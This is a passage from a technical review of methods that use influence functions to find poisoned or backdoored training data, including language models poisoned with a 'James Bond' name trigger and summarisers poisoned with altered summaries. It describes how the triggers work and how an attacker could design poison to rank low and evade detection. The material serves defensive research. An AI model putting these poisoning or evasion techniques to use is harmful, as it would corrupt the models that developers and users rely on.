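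The method would need changes to work on a two-class logistic regression model. Switching an affected example's label reverses its gradient, which multiplies every training point's influence by the same negative number. The changes in influence therefore rank the training points exactly as the original scores do. Any improvement would have to come from altering the features, and loan records have no obvious equivalent of blurring or rotating a photo. With more than two classes, a new label can turn the gradient in a direction other than the exact opposite, so the ranking can change.

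### Poisoned instructions for language models

*Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks using Influence Function* (Li, 2025) uses a similar comparison for text. The attack it tests targets instruction fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing language model on examples of tasks and correct answers. Li built a training set of 50,000 examples across ten tasks and poisoned 1,000 of them by replacing people's names with "James Bond" and changing the answer to a positive one.

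After fine-tuning on these data, the language model T5-small gave positive answers 64.4% of the time across 32 test tasks, compared with 62.1% after fine-tuning on clean data. The increase was larger on one sentiment task, from 57.7% to 68.6%. Overall accuracy did not change.

To find poisoned examples, the defender estimates each training example's influence on a set of test sentences, then reverses the meaning of those sentences and repeats the calculation. A normal example's influence should change sign, but a harmful poisoned example's influence should stay strong and roughly the same, because the model has linked the answer to the trigger instead of to the meaning.

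The main detection results come from 1,000 film review sentences, 3.3% of them poisoned, not from the set of 50,000. One such transformation was not enough, because it gave 100% recall but only 3.5% precision, which means the defender flagged about 940 of the 1,000 sentences.

Li therefore combined six transformations of three kinds: changes to individual words, changes to meaning such as paraphrases, and changes to grammar or clause order. One rule flags the examples whose influence varies most across the transformations, and it had 100% recall and 66% precision. Another flags only examples that look suspicious under several kinds of transformation, and it had 91% recall and 100% precision. The test had about 33 poisoned sentences, so the second rule caught roughly 30 of them with no false alarms.

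The variation rule does not fit the original explanation well. If poisoned examples stand out because their influence stays the same, their influence should vary less than that of clean examples. Li suggests that different transformations interact with the trigger in different ways, which would make the scores inconsistent. The rule still worked when Li set its thresholds using two kinds of transformation and tested it on the third, averaging 79% precision and 96% recall.

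Scoring 1,000 examples under six transformations took up to four hours on one graphics processor. If the time grows in proportion to the number of examples, the full set of 50,000 would take up to about 200 hours.

Li also poisoned 1% of a set of maths problems by replacing names with the same trigger and changing the answers to "James Bond always wins", then fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B on the set. Across the sentiment and maths tasks, removing the 1% to 3% of examples that the detector rated most suspicious returned the models' performance nearly to its level with clean data.

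### Filtering by influence and then by meaning

A defender who knows what kinds of harm to look for can use influence to narrow the search to suspect training points and then read their content. Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, apply this approach to models that summarise documents. Their attacker changes the summaries in the training data by reversing the sentiment, adding toxic language, altering a fact, or introducing a stereotype about a demographic group. The model then produces similarly altered summaries of ordinary documents, without any trigger.

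The defender estimates each training example's average influence on about 1,000 clean validation documents, ranks the examples by the absolute value of this influence, and runs the top 20% through four automated checks. One compares the sentiment of the summary with that of the document, and the others test for toxic content, factual contradictions and unequal descriptions of demographic groups. The defender flags any example that fails at least one check.

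Thota and Nilizadeh tested nine models on six datasets. The table shows results for two of the models when 10% of the training examples were poisoned.

| Model and attack | Poison in the top 20% | Precision after the checks | Recall after the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART-Large, sentiment | 86% | 95% | 93% |
| BART-Large, stereotypes | 78% | 90% | 88% |
| Vicuna-13B, sentiment | 80% | 90% | 88% |
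| Vicuna-13B, stereotypes | 71% | 86% | 84% |

The influence ranking and the checks both contribute to precision. If 1,000 of 10,000 training examples were poisoned, the top 20% by influence for BART-Large and the sentiment attack would contain 860 poisoned examples and 1,140 clean ones. Influence alone would therefore have a precision of 43%, and the checks raise it to 95%.

The recall figures are too high to be fractions of all the poisoned examples. The checks can only remove examples in the top 20%, so if those contain 86% of the poison, overall recall cannot be 93%. The figures would make sense as fractions of the poison that reached the second stage. Overall recall would then be about 80% in the first row of the table and 60% in the last.

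The same problem affects the test against an adaptive attacker, who spread the poison evenly over examples with high, medium and low influence. The reported recall fell from 90.4% to 73.8%. If the poison had really been spread evenly over the ranking, the top 20% would have contained only about a fifth of it, so overall recall could not have exceeded about 20%.

Thota and Nilizadeh adjust the model to increase its loss on the flagged examples instead of retraining it. This removed the harmful behaviour in 85.3% of cases on average and barely reduced summary quality. Full retraining removed it in every case but took 18 minutes, compared with 14 for the adjustment. For the bigger language models, the adjustment took about eight minutes and retraining took several hours.

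### What each method needs

All of these methods need the training data and access to the model. The table lists what else the defender has to supply.

| Method | Additional requirements |
|---|---|
| Ranking clusters by influence | Held-out data and a target function that captures the suspected harm |
| Poison Forensics | One misclassified input |
| Influence graph | The number of poisoned points, or development data for tuning it |
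| GAS with FIT | Saved checkpoints, and a set of test inputs that includes one the attack affects |
| Δ-Influence | One affected test example, suitable ways to alter it, and detection thresholds |
| Li's method for instructions | Test sentences and several ways to transform their meaning |
| Thota and Nilizadeh's filter | Validation documents and automated checks for the suspected harms |

An observed failure is a good starting point for tracing a backdoor or a targeted attack, since the wrong prediction leads directly to the training points that support it. A fairness attack may not provide such a failure. In the earlier loan example, the attack reduced the number of women approved from 45 to 35 out of 100. If the other decisions about women stayed the same, only 10 of the 65 women rejected after the attack would have been approved before it. A defender who traced one of these rejections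 at random would have about an 85% chance of picking a woman the clean model would also have rejected.

Ranking clusters avoids this choice, because the target function can measure the approval gap over everyone in the held-out data.

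## When a high influence rank misleads

An approval gap measured over everyone in the held-out data can have many causes besides poison, so the top-ranked cluster may contain no poisoned data. Poison may also rank low because the estimate is wrong, the attacker planned for the ranking, or the defender measured the wrong kind of harm.

### Honest data can rank first

Pradhan and colleagues ran GOPHER on German Credit without adding any poison. The top-ranked pattern described women aged 45 or over, who made up 5% of the training data. Removing them and retraining the model reduced its bias by 55.2%. The published percentages are consistent with a training set of 800 people, so the group probably contained only 40 women.

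The bias in this test was the gap between older and younger applicants. Most of the older applicants were labelled good risks, so the model learned to favour older applicants. Removing the 40 women weakened that link, but nothing suggests that anyone had tampered with their records.

GOPHER also found influential groups in two other datasets that had not been attacked. Adult records people's incomes, and Stop, Question and Frisk records police stops in New York. Each cell gives the share of the training data removed, then the fall in bias after retraining.

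| Dataset and model | First pattern | Second pattern | Third pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, logistic regression | 5.0% / 55.2% | 6.3% / 35.8% | 5.1% / 14.8% |
| Adult, neural network | 7.9% / 12.0% | 6.3% / 11.0% | 7.4% / 6.0% |
| Stop, Question and Frisk, logistic regression | 16.9% / 25.6% | 13.0% / 13.7% | 7.0% / 8.2% |

Part of the bias in the Adult dataset comes from how income was measured. The figures for married people describe whole households, and the data include more married men than married women. In the police data, the influential groups were Black people officers had frisked and white people they had not frisked, so the bias came from the officers' decisions.

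Some cluster comes first in every ranking, so a defender needs to know how high the top scores would be without an attack. A copy of the data from before the suspected attack could provide that comparison. If the same cluster already came first in that copy, its rank is no reason to suspect poisoning.

Small demographic groups are especially likely to rank high when the target function is a gap between groups. Suppose a simple model predicts each group's approval rate. One person accounts for a tenth of the rate in a group of 10, but only a four-hundredth in a group of 400. An unusual member of the small group therefore has 40 times as much effect on the gap as an equally unusual member of the large group.

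Deleting such people's records can do harm. When Koh and Liang removed most of the children from a hospital model's training data, the model began to misclassify many children. Deleting the 40 women from German Credit would shrink the measured gap, but it would similarly leave the model with less evidence about older women.

GOPHER can also suggest changes to a group's features instead of removing the group. On German Credit, changing the 40 women's records to describe men under 45 reduced the bias by 42.0%. Such changes help a defender see which features drive the bias, but they would be a poor repair because they replace true records with false ones.

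The top group can also depend on incidental choices. Pradhan and colleagues grouped the German Credit dataset with a decision tree fitted to single-point influence estimates. The tree split first on age when they trained the model with PyTorch, but on instalment rate when they used scikit-learn. Repeating the ranking with different software and random starting points would show which groups consistently rank high.

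### Telling poison from honest data

Pradhan and colleagues suggest combining GOPHER with other error detectors or with provenance (records of where the data came from). A bank could check whether each of the 40 women is a real customer, and who entered her record and when. Real customers would normally have joined at different times, while injected records might share a source or an upload date. Lin and colleagues found poisoned reviews much more easily after grouping the reviewers by time. Provenance is less useful if the records are incomplete or the attacker can add data through many ordinary accounts.

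The defender can also check labels against evidence the attacker could not change, such as repayment histories. An invented borrower would have no history, and an altered label would contradict the borrower's actual history. But a wrong label does not prove that anyone intended harm. Checking the incomes in the Adult dataset would turn up many misleading figures, all caused by how the data were collected.

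Machine learning systems typically treat all input errors alike and cannot distinguish accidents from deliberate manipulation, according to *Towards Identifying Intent of Data Errors* (Abdelmaksoud, Rieck and Abedjan, 2025). The paper proposes a framework that would estimate the probability that each error was intentional, but it sets out a research agenda and does not present a finished detector.

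Influence itself may help distinguish different kinds of problem. Deng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *DeMix*, keep a training point's estimated influence on every validation example instead of adding these numbers together. For training point i and M validation examples, the influence vector is

Φᵢ = [φᵢ₁, φᵢ₂, …, φᵢₘ], with m = M

where φᵢⱼ is the estimated change in the loss on validation example j if the defender removed point i. A negative entry means that removing the point should improve the prediction for that example. Deng and colleagues expect each kind of problem to leave a different pattern:

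| Problem | Typical influence vector | Repair in classification tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | Strongly negative for similar examples with correct labels | Replace the label |
| Wrong feature value | Close to zero for most examples, but erratic near the decision boundary | Replace extreme values with an average |
| Member of an underrepresented group | Strongly positive for examples from the same group | Give the point more weight |

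The last row is the most useful for avoiding false alarms. A mislabelled point and a correctly labelled point from a minority group can both have a large effect on the model, but the correctly labelled one improves predictions on the examples most like it.

DeMix learns these patterns by training a classifier on data that the researchers deliberately corrupted, so they know the correct answers. They calculate the vectors with several models and random selections of validation examples, which makes the classifier less likely to rely on quirks of one set-up. The validation data may contain errors too.

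Deng and colleagues tested DeMix on 11 tasks, including tabular prediction, recommendation and language model training. They measured performance with F1, which is high only when precision and recall are both high. On the film-rating dataset MovieLens, DeMix had an F1 of 82.1%, compared with 60.3% for a method that first flags points by their average influence. DeMix took 35.4 minutes and the other method took 32.1. Using a tenth of the validation examples cut the time to 6.6 minutes and barely changed the F1.

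DeMix was also tested on CelebA, a set of celebrity photos in which blond men are rare, with no errors added to the data. It identified members of underrepresented groups with an F1 of 71.8%, compared with 56.0% for the rival method.

Repairing data worked better than deleting it. The table shows test accuracy on Adult after the researchers corrupted half of the data.

| Training data | Accuracy |
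|---|---|
| Original data | 85.8% |
| Corrupted data | 75.3% |
| Points with harmful average influence deleted | 79.3% |
| Points flagged by DeMix deleted | 82.9% |
| Points flagged by DeMix repaired | 84.9% |

DeMix was not trained to recognise deliberate poison. A copy of a person's record with the opposite label would probably look like a labelling error, which DeMix repairs by substituting the label predicted by models trained on other parts of the data. With 56 copies and five equal parts, each of these models would train on about 45 of the copies, so the models would tend to predict the attacker's label. If DeMix flagged the honest target, the repair could change the target's correct label to the attacker's. If DeMix classified the copies as an underrepresented group instead, it would give them more weight.

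Before making automatic repairs, a defender should look for points with duplicate features and keep all the copies in the same part of the data, so that the models that check their labels have not trained on any of them.

### What the estimate measures on neural networks

The influence formula assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. Neither is usually true of neural networks, and Basu and colleagues found that influence estimates for one network correlated poorly with retraining. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divide the mismatch into five parts:

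1. **Several minima.** A network can fit its training data equally well with many different sets of parameters. The formula estimates a small move from the current set, while retraining from scratch may end at a distant one.
2. **Damping.** The number λ that practitioners add to the Hessian's diagonal also penalises movement away from the current parameters.
3. **Incomplete training.** Developers often stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. Retraining without a point can then change the model simply because it gets more training.
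4. **The straight-line approximation.** The formula assumes that the parameters change in proportion to the weight removed.
5. **The solver.** Methods that avoid computing the full inverse of the Hessian give an approximate answer.

The earlier example with training points 1, 2 and 6 shows how incomplete training confuses the comparison. Suppose training stops at θ = 2.5 instead of reaching 3. If the defender removes the 6 and trains the model fully, θ moves to 1.5, a shift of −1. Removing the point contributes −1.5 to this shift, and finishing the training contributes +0.5.

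Bae and colleagues propose a different standard of comparison, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). If θˢ is the set of parameters at which training stopped, the PBRF for removing z is the θ that minimises

(1/n) · Σ Dᵢ(θ, θˢ) − (1/n) · L(z, θ) + (λ/2) · ‖θ − θˢ‖²

The first term penalises changes in the model's predictions on the training data. Each Dᵢ is a Bregman divergence, which here measures how far the prediction for point i has moved. The second term pushes the model to fit z less well, and the third keeps the parameters close to where they started.

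In the example, with λ = 1, the PBRF shifts θ by −0.70 and the influence formula gives −0.58. Both differ from the shift of −1 under full retraining because they leave out the extra training and penalise movement.

Bae and colleagues tested the idea on real networks by removing 20 random training examples, one at a time. The table gives the rank correlation between the estimated changes in test loss and three alternatives, for networks trained on MNIST images. Retraining began from either the initial parameters or the trained model.

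| Network | Retraining from the start | Retraining from the trained model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The estimates had almost no relation to the results of retraining from scratch, but they usually ranked the examples in much the same order as the PBRF. The first three sources of mismatch were the largest in all the neural networks tested. For logistic regression with a squared penalty, all five sources were small.

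Removing one random example is a severe test, because the effect is normally tiny and variation between training runs can hide it. The effect of removing a harmful cluster might be easier to see, but it would also be harder to estimate. When Bae and colleagues removed more of the data from one network, the error from the linear approximation rose sharply, and so did the gap caused by the loss having several minima.

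For a neural network, a high rank means that the current model is sensitive to a cluster, provided the model's parameters and other predictions stay close to their current values. Bae and colleagues argue that this is enough for tasks such as finding mislabelled examples. The defender still has to retrain without the cluster, preferably several times, to find out whether deleting it would repair the model.

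*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) likewise treats its estimates for language models as approximations to the PBRF, and Choi and colleagues used a group version of it as a substitute for retraining. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for examining how models work, reports that the original form of influence functions performs poorly in practice.

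### Models with many parameters

Influence estimates can be poor even for logistic regression if the model has many parameters relative to the amount of training data. One point can then supply much of the curvature of the loss in some direction. Removing that point reduces the curvature, so the parameters can change more than the ordinary formula predicts.

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, correct each point's estimate separately:

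rescaled influence = ordinary influence / (1 − h)

For logistic regression without a penalty,

h = (1/n) · p(1 − p) · x · H⁻¹x

The point's leverage, h, is the share of the curvature it supplies in the direction its removal would move the model. In the example with points 1, 2 and 6, each point has leverage 1/3. The ordinary estimate for removing the 6 from the fully trained model is −1, and dividing this by 1 − h, or 2/3, gives the true shift of −1.5.

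Without a penalty on the parameters, the leverages of the training points add up to the number of parameters. With 20 parameters and 800 points, the average leverage is 0.025 and the correction for an average point is under 3%. With 512 parameters and 1,600 points, the size of one of the datasets in the paper, the average leverage is 0.32 and the correction is 47%. A penalty reduces both the leverages and the correction.

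Rubinstein and Hopkins compared both estimates with retraining on five classification tasks that used images, emails and sounds. They removed 0.1% to 5% of the training data, choosing random points, points close to one another, or points with high estimated influence. The rescaled estimates were close to the true changes in nearly every case, while the ordinary ones were usually too small. The paper graphs the results but gives no overall figure for the gain in accuracy.

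Rubinstein and Hopkins suggest that ordinary estimates are too small but often still rank groups well, because points often need similar corrections. But leverage can vary between points, and the ordinary estimates misranked groups in the task of distinguishing cats from dogs. The rescaled estimates remained accurate on that task but were less reliable on the sound dataset.

Rescaling is much less helpful for identical copies. In the earlier least-squares example, two poisoned points together supplied 40% of the curvature, so each had a leverage of 0.2. The rescaled estimate for removing both is −0.24/0.8 = −0.30, compared with a second-order estimate of −0.375 and a true shift of −0.40.

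The problem grows with the number of copies. If 56 identical copies supply 90% of the curvature in their direction, each has a leverage of only 0.016, because the other 55 supply the same curvature. Rescaling therefore raises the estimate by less than 2%. If the curvature stays constant as the model moves, the true effect of removing all the copies is ten times the ordinary estimate. Rubinstein and Hopkins' accuracy guarantee assumes that different points affect the model in nearly unrelated directions, which is false for identical copies because they all affect it in the same direction.

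A Newton step avoids the problem by using the Hessian of the points that remain after the defender removes the whole cluster:

Δ = (H without S)⁻¹ · (sum of ∇L(z, θ*) over the points z in S)

In this formula, the Hessian is a sum over the remaining points instead of an average. It must be inverted again for each cluster, which takes a lot of computation for a large network but very little for logistic regression with 20 parameters and 20 clusters. The formula gives the exact shift in the least-squares example.

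### A controlled test on language models

A defender also needs to know whether the training examples with the highest influence have the suspected property. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested this on language models built like GPT-2 and trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens.

The researchers removed every training sentence they could find that had a certain property, such as a grammatical construction or a statement of a particular fact. They trained one model on the full data and another without those sentences. They kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong, which suggests that the removed sentences had taught the first model the answer. Finally, they ranked the training sentences by influence and counted how many of the top ten had the property.

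The test covered three ways of estimating influence. To focus on the property, the researchers subtracted each training sentence's influence on an incorrect answer from its influence on the correct one. The table shows the best reported results for the models trained on the most data.

| Property | Share of the top ten with the property |
|---|---|
| "There is" or "there are" with a suitable quantity word | Up to 86% |
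| Word order in certain questions | Up to 51% |
| Words such as "anymore" that need a negative context | Up to 51% |
| Matching reflexives, such as "the boy hurt himself" | Up to 30% |
| Facts, model trained on a general collection of texts | Up to 35% |
| Facts, model trained on Wikipedia | Up to 26% |

Many of the other highly ranked sentences were still relevant. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn to complete "the boy hurt" with "himself". For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten mentioned only one of the two things the fact connected, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both.

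Clean texts with a high influence rank would be false alarms for a defender searching for poisoned text. They could share a name or a grammatical pattern with the poison and still come from honest authors. Deleting everything near the top of the list would remove useful data, so the defender would need to read the list to find the sentences that contain the suspected content.

BM25, a standard method for ranking texts by the words they share with a query, did better than the influence methods on reflexives, where it had perfect precision. It matched the best influence method on question word order and did worse on everything else.

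Some of the false alarms came from dividing each gradient by its length, a correction that Hammoudeh and Lowd use to stop poisoned points that the model fits well from ranking too low. In the Wikipedia test, 22% of the top-ranked sentences had no main verb, as in "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to the correction, which increases the weight of a single name in a very short text.

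The models were small by current standards, and the researchers trained each one only once. The filters missed some relevant sentences, so the true precision could be somewhat higher. The properties were ordinary features of language, so deliberately planted text might be easier or harder to find.

### Poison designed to rank low

An attacker who knows how the ranking works can try to make the poison appear harmless, for example by exploiting errors in the estimate so that the poison's estimated effect is small even though its true effect is large. Rubinstein and Hopkins illustrate the danger by adding a single mislabelled image to a training set of cars and trucks to try to change one prediction. Ordinary influence tended to underestimate the effect of removing the image, while the rescaled estimate was much closer.

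Their experiment compares estimated and actual effects but does not measure how often a detector would catch the image. They also did not try to tune the image against the rescaled estimate. They do not expect rescaling to be a secure general defence, and an attacker who knew about it could look for its weaknesses, such as its poor performance on groups of similar points.

Retraining is the defender's best response to an attack on the influence estimate. If removing a cluster reduces the harm, the defender will see this in the retrained model, even if the cluster's estimated influence was low. With 20 clusters, the defender can retrain 20 times, leaving out a different cluster each time. For larger models, the defender could retrain without the top few clusters and a random sample of the rest, so that any cluster might be tested, even one with a low score.

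Retraining does not help if each cluster contains too little poison to matter by itself. Suppose 10% of the data is poisoned and the attacker has spread the poison evenly over 20 equal clusters. Deleting any two clusters removes 10% of the poison and 10% of the clean data, so 10% of the remaining data is still poisoned. Clean points with opposing influence can also mask the poison in a mixed cluster.

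The defender can respond by changing how the data are grouped. Poisoned points with ordinary and varied features may still push the model in a common direction, so clustering by gradient might bring them together. Grouping by source could also work if the attacker used only a few accounts. The defender can also repeat the clustering with different features, numbers of clusters and random starting points, then look for points that often land in harmful clusters. Removing several clusters at once is possible too, but 20 clusters give 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three, so the defender would have to estimate the effect of removing most of these combinations instead of retraining for each.

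Pradhan and colleagues did not test cluster ranking against an attacker who knew about it. The nearest evidence comes from other detectors. For example, in one direction of the adaptive test of renormalised influence, the defender repaired the targeted prediction but found only 17.5% of the poisoned points.

An attacker who tries to evade detection by lowering the influence of poisoned points or moving them to other clusters may make them less effective, as happened when Shan and colleagues' attacker moved poisoned images closer to clean ones. But the attacker may be able to compensate by adding more poisoned points, so a defender cannot count on the attack being weaker.

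### Measuring the wrong harm

Even with accurate influence estimates and good clusters, the method will still miss the poison if the attack has little or no effect on the target function. Suppose the target function is the average loss over 1,000 held-out examples. An attack that raises the loss on one of them from 0.1 to 4 raises the average by only about 0.004. The average may not change at all if the targeted example is not in the held-out set, or if the attack uses a hidden trigger that appears in none of the held-out inputs.

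Fairness targets have similar blind spots. In the earlier loan example, the model approved 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women. Suppose half of the women are under 45, and an attack changes the approvals as follows:

| Group | Approved before | Approved after |
|---|---|---|
| 100 men | 60 | 60 |
| 50 women under 45 | 25 | 10 |
| 50 women aged 45 or over | 20 | 35 |

The gap between men and women is 0.15 before and after, although younger women have lost more than half of their approvals. A defender would have to measure the gap by age as well as gender. The choice of groups matters because Pradhan and colleagues measured age bias on German Credit, while Mehrabi and colleagues attacked predictions for men and women on the same dataset. A defender who used an age-based target to look for the gender attack could end up investigating the 40 older women.

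The ranking can also change with the definition of fairness. Besides statistical parity, GOPHER supports equal opportunity, which compares the groups' true positive rates, and predictive parity, which compares how often each group's favourable predictions are correct. Poison that changes one of these measures may have little effect on the others.

In the language model test, the ranking could mislead even when the target was a single prediction. For reflexives and words such as "anymore", ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone did not reliably find the relevant training data. Sindlinger and colleagues had to subtract the influence on an incorrect sentence that differed only in the property of interest. A defender tracing a wrong prediction could similarly subtract the score for the right label from the score for the wrong one.

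One remedy is to rank the clusters several times, each time by their estimated influence on a different target, such as the loss for one class, the gap between two groups, or the loss on the worst-predicted examples. With the additive estimate, each new target requires only one more inverse-Hessian calculation. An influence vector for each cluster would show its effect on every held-out example. None of these rankings or vectors will expose a hidden trigger unless some held-out inputs contain it.

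Using more targets also produces more false alarms. Suppose a defender ranks 20 clean clusters by their influence on each of ten unrelated targets and inspects the top two each time. A given cluster has a 65% chance of being inspected at least once. Real targets overlap, so the figure would usually be lower, but the defender should still confirm each suspicion on fresh held-out data.
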